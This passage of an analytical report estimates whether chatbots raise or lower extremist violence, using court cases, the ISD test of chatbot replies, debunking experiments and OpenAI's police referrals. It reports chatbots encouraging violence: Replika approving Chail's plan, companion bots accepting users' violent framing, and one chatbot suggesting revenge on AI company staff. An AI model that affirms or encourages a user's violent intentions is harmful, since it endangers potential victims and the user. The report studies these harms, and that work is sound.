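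Many other things were pushing him in the same direction. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and his attempts to join the police and the armed forces had failed. Hilliard found that Chail was depressed, was probably autistic, and had become psychotic by the day of the offence. Since childhood, Chail had also seen or imagined four figures, three men and a woman, and he told one psychiatrist that they said he was on the right path. He came to believe that Sarai and the woman were the same person. Some of the chatbot's encouragement therefore duplicated what he was already getting from these figures.

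Without Sarai, Chail would probably have confided in nobody, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have replaced a friend who would have objected. He wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone else, and that the day before he had explained his plan to a horse in a field. He sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing the planned killing only four minutes before he surrendered.

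The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but one on each side thought the chatbot might have encouraged him. Dr Brown, who treated him, thought his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, thought it may have reinforced his intentions, but neither psychiatrist estimated how much difference it made.

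Chail had formed the plan months earlier and had bought the crossbow 23 days before he started talking to Sarai, so he would probably have gone to Windsor anyway. But he kept asking whether he was mad, or still a good person, so he may have had doubts, and the chatbot may have helped to settle them. A reasonable guess is a 70 to 95 per cent chance that he would have made the same attempt without it. On that guess, his case adds 0.05 to 0.3 of an attempted attack to the uplift.

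The chatbot may also have made the attempt less deadly. Chail told police in February 2022 that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. But on the day of his arrest Chail had told a nurse that he knew his purpose was to kill the Queen, which gives some reason to doubt the later account. If that account is true, the chatbot slightly raised the chance that he would go to the castle and lowered the chance that he would shoot anyone there. The case would count as harm in an estimate of attempted attacks but might count as a benefit in an estimate of deaths.

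### Pirkkala and Palm Springs

On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The court convicted him, but a psychiatric evaluation found him not criminally responsible, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. Police said he had made hundreds of queries to an AI system before the attack. *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) notes that he also sent a newspaper a manifesto, which he allegedly wrote with help from ChatGPT.

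He may not have had an extremist belief for a chatbot to influence. In *AI at the Centre*, Baumgartner (2025) takes his deliberate choice of girls as a clear sign of misogyny. But according to Cliffipedia's *List of school attacks in Finland*, a copy of a Wikipedia page, his stated motive in the manifesto was to feel excitement in life and to go to prison. These could both be true, since he could have attacked for those reasons and chosen girls out of misogyny.

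Varga reports that the boy used ChatGPT over about six months of preparation. Varga argues that chatbots can radicalise people, but he treats the chatbot in this case as a planning tool. Its replies over those months might have sustained the boy's intention to attack, which would belong in the estimate, but that is a guess. There is no good basis for giving it a probability without the conversations and the date when the boy decided to attack.

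The Palm Springs case is easier to interpret. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, who believed that humans should not reproduce, bombed a fertility clinic in California, killing himself and injuring four others. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reported that he had met Daniel Park in fringe online forums where both expressed this belief. Prosecutors alleged that Park supplied materials for the bomb and stayed with Bartkus for about two weeks while they experimented. Park also tried to recruit other people on social media, according to NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). Park died in custody that June, so no court tested the allegations.

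Bartkus's known chatbot use was three days before Park's visit, when he researched explosives, according to the Long Beach Post's report on the prosecutors' press release. By then he already held the belief and had found someone who shared it. If the allegations are true, Park could have given him most of what a recruiter would, including agreement, company and materials. The chatbot may have made the bombing easier, but there is no evidence in this record that it changed his beliefs or encouraged him.

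| Question | Chail | Pirkkala | Palm Springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the belief come before the known chatbot use? | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| First known use before the attack | 23 days | About 6 months | Nearly 4 months |
| What the chatbot is known to have supplied | Affection, approval and some objections | Help with planning | Technical information |
| Main other influences | Isolation, failed applications, mental illness | Mental illness; possibly misogyny | Online forums and an alleged accomplice |
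| Attack likely without the chatbot? | Probably | Unknown | Probably |

Only Chail's case contains evidence that a chatbot encouraged the attacker, and none of the three contains evidence that a chatbot created an extremist belief. News coverage could still describe all three as attacks "linked to AI".

### The plots that ICCT identified

In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) published an analysis of plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America. ICCT had identified "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots since the beginning of 2025, but it analysed twelve "violent plots" supported by chatbots. The extra case might be older than 2025 or not clearly extremist, or one of the numbers might be a mistake. Eleven is the figure to use for extremist plots since 2025, as a minimum.

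Neither number counts people whom chatbots radicalised. ICCT looked for operational use, meaning a role for AI in preparing an attack, and listed all twelve plots for that reason. The list is therefore not evidence that chatbots had no influence on the plotters' beliefs. Some of the plotters may also have discussed their grievances with a chatbot, but a search for planning help is a poor way to find out how many.

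The database described in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) has the same limitation. It covers plots in which AI helped with planning, and shows that plotters used AI to learn, to picture an attack and to get personalised guidance. The database is useful for studying planning help, but it would leave out a plotter who talked to a chatbot only about his anger.

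Varga's cases come closer to the question of belief, because he argues that chatbots can shape a person's grievances and intentions even when no extremist is directing the process. But he picks out only one of the five recent cases he discusses as a clear illustration, the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, and he relies on allegations in lawsuits for it. He acknowledges that the evidence doesn't prove a single causal pathway and consists mainly of case studies done after an attack. He also developed a product that monitors people's conversations with AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the threat but doesn't make his argument wrong.

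### How many attackers would have used chatbots anyway

Suppose that half of all people use chatbots and that chatbots have no effect on violence. About half of all attackers would then be chatbot users. Europol counted 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in the EU in 2025, most of them by lone actors or small groups. If each attack had one attacker, about 22 of the attackers would be chatbot users by coincidence. Police arrested 486 people for terrorism offences that year, and about 243 of them would also be chatbot users by coincidence.

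The eleven plots ICCT counted are far fewer than that, although they cover two continents and almost two years. ICCT included only plots publicly known to have involved AI in their preparation, and most chatbot use has nothing to do with attacks, so the low count doesn't mean that chatbots prevent attacks.

The number of plotters expected to get planning help from a chatbot by chance depends on how people in general look things up. Nearly every plotter has to find something out. If people in general take a third of their questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine, plotters will take about a third of theirs to one too. As more people switch to chatbots, more plots will involve AI, even if the total number of plots stays the same.

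In the British attachment trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship or support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. If attackers were like these participants, 15 of the 45 would have used AI this way at least once that year, and about two would have done so daily. It would therefore not be surprising to find one or two attackers a year with a daily AI companion, even if companions were harmless.

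Real attackers are younger than the general population, so their chatbot use should be compared with that of people the same age. According to Euronews (2026), young people and minors accounted for 42 per cent of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025. Suppose that 80 per cent of young people and 40 per cent of everyone else use chatbots, and that young people are 15 per cent of the population. Then 46 per cent of the population would use chatbots, which would suggest about 21 users among the 45 attackers. But if 42 per cent of the attackers are young, the expected number is about 26. Someone who used the population average would find five more users than expected and might blame chatbots for a difference caused by age.

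A real effect is just as hard to see in these numbers. The table shows how many of the 45 attackers would be chatbot users if chatbots had no effect, and how many would be if using one doubled a person's risk of attacking. The shares in the first column are invented.

| Share of comparable people who use chatbots | Users among 45 attackers if chatbots have no effect | Users among 45 attackers if they double the risk |
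|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 15 |
| 50% | 22 or 23 | 30 |
| 80% | 36 | 40 |

Of every 100 comparable people, 80 use chatbots and 20 don't. If users are twice as likely to attack, as in the last row, the ratio of users to non-users among attackers is 160 to 20. Users then make up 160/180, or 89 per cent, of attackers, which is 40 out of 45.

If chatbots doubled their users' risk of carrying out an attack, they would have caused 20 of the 45 attacks. Yet the number of users among the attackers would be only four higher than if chatbots had no effect. Chance could easily produce that difference, since even with no effect the number would vary between about 31 and 41 in most years. As chatbots become more common, an attacker's use of one tells us less about whether chatbots contribute to attacks.

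The rise in the total from 25 to 45 would be easier to see, but its cause would be unclear, because the EU's total has changed by more than 20 from one year to the next.

### Why the lists grow

Broekaert and Webber report a notable rise in cases during 2025. Some of the rise may reflect a real change in how people prepare attacks, but the number of recorded cases would grow anyway, because more people use chatbots and more investigators check for chatbot use. In the cases above, Finnish police counted the boy's queries and American prosecutors put Bartkus's chatbot records in a press release, but a few years earlier investigators might not have thought to look for such evidence.

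These two causes multiply. Suppose that in one year 25 of 100 attackers use chatbots and the public learns of a fifth of those cases, so a list includes five. In a later year, 50 of 100 attackers use chatbots and the public learns of three-fifths of those cases, so the list includes 30. The list is six times as long, although the number of attackers hasn't changed. Varga wants threat-assessment teams to ask routinely which AI systems a person uses and what the person discusses with them. This could well help the teams, but it would also lengthen the lists.

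Some cases will also be missing, because attackers may delete their accounts or use chatbots that keep no records, and police have little reason to search for encouragement from a chatbot when they already have enough evidence to convict. Chatbots could therefore have encouraged more attackers than we know of, and the known cases could still make chatbots seem to cause more violence than they do.

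### The users who did nothing

To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many people had similar conversations and attacked nobody. These people don't appear in court files, and neither do peaceful viewers of extremist videos. Varga points out that the chatbot records are on the companies' servers, so developers could at least count these conversations.

A count would show how dangerous such users are, but finding out whether the chatbot made them more dangerous requires a comparison with similar people who never attacked. Suppose researchers found that 30 of 100 attackers had asked a chatbot to approve of violence. If 30 per cent of non-attackers with the same grievances had also asked, the finding would not be evidence that chatbots made people more dangerous. If only 10 per cent had, the attackers' odds of having asked would be almost four times those of the non-attackers.

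Even that would not settle the matter, because people who are close to attacking have more reason to ask for approval. Researchers would have to match people by how close they were to attacking before they started using a chatbot, which is why the dates in the first two questions matter so much. Chail, for example, had a plan and a crossbow before he started talking to Sarai. He should be compared with other people who had a plan and a weapon but no chatbot, and nobody knows how many of them go ahead.

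## Harm that chatbots prevent or help to detect

Uplift is the harm chatbots cause minus the harm they prevent. If chatbots push ten people into attacking somebody in one year and talk six others out of it, the uplift is four attacks. The ten attacks would reach the courts and the news, but the six prevented attacks would not appear in any list of known cases, so researchers have to estimate their number from other evidence.

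Chatbots might reduce violence by changing a would-be attacker's mind, or by leaving a record that leads the police to that person. These effects belong at different points in the estimate because its count of attacks includes foiled ones. Talking someone out of an attack therefore lowers the count, while helping the police foil one leaves the count unchanged but can save lives.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

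In two experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants named one they believed and gave their reasons, and a chatbot instructed to change their minds responded to those reasons. The effects were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.36 SD for the open conversation about basic income. Pooled studies of ordinary corrections find modest effects that are often smaller among committed believers.

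Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans and removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The chatbot still worked when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and when its replies were half as long. It also worked when participants read a single message written for them instead of having a conversation. It became much less effective only when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or arguments. The researchers suggest that people might persuade as well as the chatbot if they had the same evidence, but few people know anyone who has learned the details of every theory.

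A chatbot has fewer facts to offer when a theory is only days old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could still reduce belief. They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first and 1,042 in the second all believed conspiracy theories about the event. In each experiment, the chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 (0.38 and 0.37 SD), compared with a conversation about something else.

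Part of the gap between these results and those of 2024 may come from measuring effects in standard deviations. The experiments select people who already believe a theory, so their starting answers are close together, and a small shift in points becomes a large one in standard deviations. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot lowered belief by about 7.5 points, both in the theory participants had described and on a general question about a cover-up. That was 0.37 SD for the theory but only 0.29 SD for the general question, because answers to the general question varied more.

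Some participants read a list of the known facts instead of talking to the chatbot. The chatbot reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list did in the Trump experiment and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. Most of its effect therefore went beyond what a standard fact sheet would have achieved. Since a single tailored message also worked in *Just the Facts*, the advantage probably comes from answering a person's own reasons rather than from the conversation itself.

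The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, and the chatbot had no effect on it. Average support was about 12 points with or without the debunking conversation, so there was little room for it to fall. Researchers would have to recruit people who support violence to find out whether a chatbot can reduce that support.

Later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had not changed conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

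### Who would choose to be corrected

Results on debunking need the same scepticism as results on harmful persuasion. In these studies, researchers recruited the participants and told the chatbot to argue against their beliefs. Outside a study, a believer can close the window or switch to a chatbot that agrees, such as Arya. People prefer sycophantic chatbots, and hardly anyone who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement went on to chat. The tenfold field discount also applies if a chatbot adds corrections to conversations about something else.

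That discount doesn't apply when a user raises a conspiracy theory himself. Mainstream chatbots often disagree without special instructions, so some debunking must happen in ordinary use. It probably reaches curious and undecided people more often than committed believers, who have less reason to ask. Committed believers who stay in the conversation may not be harder to persuade. In the Kirk experiment, the effect was somewhat larger among people with stronger beliefs, while there was no clear difference in the Trump experiment.

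Even successful debunking prevents few attacks, because very few sympathisers ever attack anyone. At the rough rate given earlier, one attack a year for every 250,000 sympathisers, a chatbot would have to change the minds of that many typical sympathisers to prevent one attack a year. An estimate that discounts harmful persuasion for this reason must also discount debunking.

### Redirecting users before they act

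A chatbot might prevent more violence by calming someone who is close to acting. In the ISD test, only Claude consistently de-escalated conversations while recognising signs of radicalisation. Three-quarters of its replies challenged or redirected the user and offered resources. ChatGPT and Grok did so about as often, but Dukić and colleagues didn't find them as consistent.

The mainstream chatbots offered resources less often as the pretend user moved closer to action, even though someone who wants to act most needs to know where to get help. Replies that challenged the user and included resources fell from 45 per cent when he was curious to 36 per cent when he wanted to act. Challenges without resources rose from 8 to 20 per cent, so the overall share of replies that challenged him hardly changed.

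About a quarter of the replies that challenged the user were followed by one that accepted his framing. The share was 38 per cent for replies in which the chatbot declined to engage, though there were only 34 of these. Declining to engage may therefore do less to interrupt escalation than arguing does.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Ending the conversation stops the chatbot from encouraging the user's violent ideas or objecting to them. Whether this reduces violence depends on whether the user then turns to a relative, an extremist forum or a less careful chatbot. Dukić and colleagues want companies to develop responses beyond refusals and bans, including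 ways to refer people who pose no imminent danger.

Some researchers hope to build chatbots for preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE). Existing online programmes often show a person one advertisement or warning, after which they move on, whereas a chatbot could keep talking with them until they were ready to meet a professional. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) reports that such chatbots have shown promise in mental health but remain largely untested against extremism.

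The prevention workers Blasiak's team consulted agreed that chatbots should support human relationships rather than replace them. They feared that users would see a prevention chatbot as surveillance, and that one badly judged message could permanently put someone off seeking help. Blasiak would restrict the first uses to low-risk, early-stage cases, which is sensible but means early trials would show little about people close to violence. For now, an estimate should allow for some prevention of this kind without assigning it a measured effect.

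### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack without telling the police. The attack may not count as extremist, but it shows that violence can follow when a company sees a warning sign that the police don't.

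OpenAI's fullest description of the case is a letter to Canada's AI minister by O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the attacker's account, and staff reviewed it. They decided it broke the usage rules but did not show "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police. OpenAI banned the account, but this didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account and reported it to them.

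OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can refer the case, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months" earlier, so it must have started before the attack. If OpenAI had already banned an account under the old criteria, it would have had to review the account again to apply the new ones.

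OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. Software flags conversations, trained staff read them in context, and the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation. OpenAI still tells the police only when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others, but it now accepts more kinds of evidence of that risk.

OpenAI's failure to report the account doesn't count as uplift. Without chatbots, OpenAI would have had no conversations to read, so the police would have known no more than they did, unless the attacker had instead told a person who raised the alarm. The case does show a missed chance to prevent harm. If a referral had a 30 per cent chance of stopping the attack, to use an invented figure, the missed chance counts as 0.3 of a prevented attack. The police would have had eight months to act, though they might have lost interest in that time.

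Any encouragement in ChatGPT's replies would count as uplift, but outsiders have struggled to check for it. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the magazine *Mother Jones* found the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026).

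### Referrals and false alarms

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That pace would mean about 800 a year, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or concerned a threat to a particular person. Nobody outside the company can tell how many involved extremism.

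OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples, and neither is about an extremist plot. One is about cyberstalking in Florida, and the other is about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag, so they must have arrested him in June, before the period that the 200 referrals cover.

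The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved several lives, but if it was wrong, a man spent almost two months in custody because of what he typed. The replies would matter in either case because they would show what he was responding to.

OpenAI's regular statistics don't show how often it is wrong when it refers users to the police over possible violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation for the first half of 2026, along with government requests for user data, but doesn't list referrals about violence. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026. That report would be much more useful if it gave the number of referrals that the police investigated and dismissed, and the number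 about people the police already knew.

False alarms are hard to avoid because future attackers are rare. Blasiak notes that software for identifying people at risk of extremism often flags the wrong people, and that most of it classifies posts rather than people. The invented example below assumes about 100 million users. The software flags 90 per cent of future attackers and one in a thousand other people. Staff then dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms, but also a fifth of the attackers the software flagged.

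| | Future attackers | Other people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Referred after human review | 72 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |

Although this system would be far better than any known to exist, 14 of every 15 people it reported would be harmless. A looser threshold would raise that proportion. If it led staff to pass on 85 of the 90 attackers but also 5,000 other people, the police would learn of 13 more attackers and investigate 4,000 more harmless users. The looser threshold could still be worthwhile if each check took an hour, but not if a check usually meant weeks in custody.

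Human review also takes time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI who can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If the software flags more cases than they can read, they may not read a correct warning until after an attack.

### Confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend

Most lone attackers let someone know about their beliefs or intentions, and that person sometimes calls the police, as Justin Sullivan's father did. A chatbot could reduce this leakage, because someone who can discuss his plan every night with a listener that never objects or gets upset may feel less need to tell his family. The experiments found that sycophantic chatbots reduce the need to discuss a problem with someone close, but nobody has tested this with violent plans.

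People may also tell a chatbot about plans they would otherwise have told nobody. Jaswant Singh Chail hid his plan from almost everyone but told his Replika chatbot about it eight days before he entered the castle grounds. A reviewer who read that message promptly would have had a week to alert the police.

Whether detection improves depends on how many disclosures move from people to chatbots and how well companies act on them. Suppose, with invented figures, that without chatbots 40 of every 100 plotters would tell a friend or relative, and that the police would stop ten of them as a result. Once chatbots are available, 20 of those 40 confide only in a chatbot. If the police still stop the same share of those who tell a friend or relative, they stop five plotters this way instead of ten. But another 20 plotters, who would have told nobody, also confide in a chatbot. Companies could then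 see the plans of 40 people, and would have to help the police stop five of them, or one in eight, to make up for the loss.

A friend has some advantages over a company, since he may know that the plotter has bought a crossbow and can talk to the plotter before anyone involves the police. But he may also be afraid to report someone he loves. Some of OpenAI's measures could involve families again. The company already notifies parents who have linked their account to their child's if it deactivates the child's account for breaking its rules on violence. It is also working on notifying them when it pauses an account because the child repeatedly discussed violence.

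None of this works for a model that someone downloads and runs on his own computer, because no company can read the conversations or close the account. The police may find the conversations after an arrest, but by then they already know about him. Publicity about referrals could also push more careful plotters towards such models, leaving companies to catch mainly the careless ones. If half of the 40 plotters in the example used such a model, companies would have to help stop one in four of the remaining 20 to make up the same loss.

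## A worked estimate

Suppose a country has 50 million adult chatbot users, and that 50 of them a year would plot extremist violence if chatbots didn't exist. Each plotter acts alone, and a plot counts whether or not the police foil it. Both numbers are invented, and 50 plotters is probably too many. EU countries reported 45 attacks for 2025 among about 370 million adults, which would be about six a year in a country of this size. Only 10 of the 27 member states had any attacks, according to Cook (2026), *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*. The results below are proportional to the number of plotters, so six plotters instead of 50 would mean about an eighth as many extra plots.

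### Why the bell-curve method fails

One way to estimate the uplift is to assume that propensity to violence follows a bell curve, as height does, with most people near the average and very few at the extremes. If one person in a million plots an attack, plotters are the people at least 4.75 standard deviations (SD) above the average. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD. If chatbots moved all 50 million people that far towards violence, the threshold would be 4.39 SD above the new average. About 5.6 people in a million would pass it, which makes 280 plotters instead of 50.

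In the same trial, eight weeks of covert persuasion produced a shift of 0.034 SD, which gives 59 plotters, nine more than with no shift. The larger shift is about ten times this one but adds about 25 times as many plotters (230), because the number of people falls very steeply towards the end of a bell curve.

Neither answer is usable. The 0.36 SD is a shift in opinions about a universal basic income, about half a point on a five-point scale, and there is no way to convert that into a propensity to attack people. The method also assumes that all 50 million people have had a conversation that few of them have had, and that the one person in a million who is closest to violence would change their views as much as the average voter.

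The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. The logistic distribution resembles a bell curve in the middle but has more people at the extremes. With the same starting rate and the same shifts, it gives 96 plotters instead of 280, and 53 instead of 59. Researchers can't use a questionnaire to determine which curve is right at the one-in-a-million extreme.

The smaller figure adjusts the larger one for real life only for people who hadn't raised the subject. Someone who brings a grievance to a chatbot gets a whole conversation about it. We also can't scale up the covert result for such a person, because Velez and colleagues found that the third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

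A rise from 50 plotters to 280 would also be hard to miss. As chatbots spread, attacks in the EU fell from 120 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use*, and then to 45 in 2025. Other causes could have hidden a small increase, but they are very unlikely to have hidden a fivefold one.

### A formula for people already at risk

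A better method starts from the people who might plot an attack and asks what a chatbot changes for them:

*extra plots = 50 × e × r × (RR − 1)*

- *e* is the share of the at-risk group who discuss their grievance with a chatbot.
- *r* is the share of those people whose grievance the chatbot reinforces.
- *RR*, the relative risk, is how many times as likely those people are to plot as they would have been without chatbots. An RR of 1 means no effect, and an RR of 1.5 means that the risk is half as high again.

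Suppose the at-risk group has 500,000 members, of whom one in 10,000 plots an attack each year, which gives the 50 plotters. If 30 per cent of the group discuss their grievance with a chatbot, and the chatbot reinforces it for 20 per cent of them, that is 30,000 people. Three of them would have plotted an attack that year anyway. With an RR of 1.5, 4.5 of them do, so chatbots have added 1.5 plotters a year.

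The size of the group doesn't affect the estimate. If it had 1.5 million members, each would be a third as likely to plot, and the answer would still be 1.5. This helps because surveys disagree widely about how many people sympathise with violence. But the formula assumes that people who confide in a chatbot were at average risk for the group beforehand. If they were already twice as likely to plot as the rest of the group, they would account for 46 per cent of the plotters instead of 30, and the estimate would rise to about 2.3.

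RR compares a person with the same person in a world without chatbots, where he might have read the same claims in a forum or talked to another extremist. The estimate therefore needs no further discount for these alternatives.

The formula leaves out people whom a chatbot brings into the at-risk group by changing their beliefs. If chatbots enlarged the group by 1 per cent and the newcomers were as dangerous as the existing members, there would be another 0.5 plots a year. If the newcomers were a fifth as dangerous, which seems more plausible for people who have only just changed their minds, there would be another 0.1. Nobody has measured how much chatbots enlarge the group or how dangerous the newcomers are, so the three cases below cover only people who already have a grievance.

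### Where the inputs come from

Public surveys give a rough idea of *e*. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10 per cent of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 per cent for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

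The low value of *e*, 0.1, matches the figure for all adults. The middle and high values, 0.3 and 0.5, are guesses. They are higher because people with a violent grievance may confide in chatbots more than others do, perhaps because they have fewer people to talk to. Even 0.1 could be too high, since someone can ask for advice about a divorce without mentioning that he hates migrants. It could also be too low, because a grievance can come up in a conversation about the news.

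The closest evidence for *r* is the share of replies in the ISD test that accepted the user's framing without challenge. Dukić and colleagues found that this share was 3 to 7 per cent for four general-purpose chatbots, about 20 per cent across all nine mainstream systems, and 42 to 49 per cent for the companions Replika and Nomi. The values 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 are based on these results, although *r* describes people rather than replies.

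The two could differ a lot. If each reply had a 5 per cent chance of accepting the user's framing, independently of the others, 40 per cent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one such reply. But these replies cluster. In the mainstream systems, 39 per cent of them were followed by another, about twice the overall rate, so fewer conversations contain one than if the replies were independent. A single uncritical reply among nine objections also may not reinforce anything.

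*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them, and found 82 messages in which users expressed thoughts of violence against others. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

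According to the paper's text, the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17 per cent of such cases, but a caption gives 33.3 per cent for encouragement and 16.7 per cent for discouragement. Both encouragement figures lie between the low and high values of *r*. They are probably too high for most users, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm, and at least four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model.

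RR is an assumption in all three cases, since no study has measured it. The case of Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, gives a rough comparison. If there was a 70 to 95 per cent chance that he would have made the same attempt without his chatbot, and the attempt was certain with it, his RR was between 1.05 and 1.4, though that range is a guess about one man. In a Belgian survey, people who came across extremist material more often were twice as likely to have committed political violence, and selection may explain part of that. An RR of 3 is therefore high for a whole group, though it could be right for someone who has a weapon and is wavering.

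| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters a year without chatbots | 50 | 50 | 50 | Assumed |
| *e*, share who discuss the grievance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Assumed; the low value matches a survey of the public |
| *r*, share whom the chatbot reinforces | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Assumed; based on shares of test replies |
| *RR*, relative risk of plotting | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 | Assumed; no direct evidence |
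| Share of plots completed | 18% or 58% | 18% or 58% | 18% or 58% | Sourced, from British offender records |

### Three cases, and what to subtract

The low case gives 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.025 extra plots a year, or one every 40 years. The middle case gives 50 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5 a year. The high case gives 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 25 a year, which would be 50% more plots than without chatbots.

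To estimate how many plots become completed attacks, we can use the British completion rates from Kenyon and colleagues, which are 18 per cent for attackers who radicalised primarily online and 58 per cent for those who radicalised primarily offline. We show both because plotters who confide in a chatbot may not resemble either group.

Estimating how many plots chatbots prevent requires separate assumptions. Slightly more than half of the mainstream replies in the ISD test challenged or redirected the user. If chatbots do the same for half of the people who discuss a grievance, and this lowers those people's risk of plotting by a tenth, they prevent 50 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 plots in the middle case. The half is based on a share of replies rather than people, and the tenth is invented.

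| Per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra plots | 0.025 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Extra completed attacks at 18% | 0.005 | 0.27 | 4.5 |
| Extra completed attacks at 58% | 0.015 | 0.87 | 14.5 |
| Plots prevented | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Net extra plots | −0.2 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Net extra completed attacks | −0.13 to −0.04 | 0.14 to 0.44 | 4.3 to 13.8 |

In the low case, chatbots prevent more plots than they add, so an estimate that counted only the harmful conversations would get the direction of the effect wrong. In the middle case, prevented plots offset half of the added ones, and would offset all of them if a challenge lowered the risk by a fifth instead of a tenth. In the high case, they offset only a small share.

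Companies' reports to the police are additional to this. If they led the police to foil just one attack a year that would otherwise have succeeded, the middle case would have fewer completed attacks than a world without chatbots.

### Which input matters most

The high case is 1,000 times the low one. To see how much each input contributes to this range, we can vary one at a time and keep the other two at their middle values.

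| Input changed | Extra plots at its low value | Extra plots at its high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| *r* | 0.375 | 3.75 | 10 |
| *RR* | 0.3 | 6 | 20 |

RR affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Developers could measure *e* and *r* much better by counting conversations on their own servers, but even if they were exactly 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate would still range from 0.3 to 6 extra plots. Whether online plotters are less competent is one of the smaller uncertainties, since the choice between the two completion rates changes the number of completed attacks by a factor of only about three.

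The low and high cases are also less likely than they look, because each requires all three inputs to be extreme in the same direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to account for this. Experts give a range of plausible values for each input, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of results.

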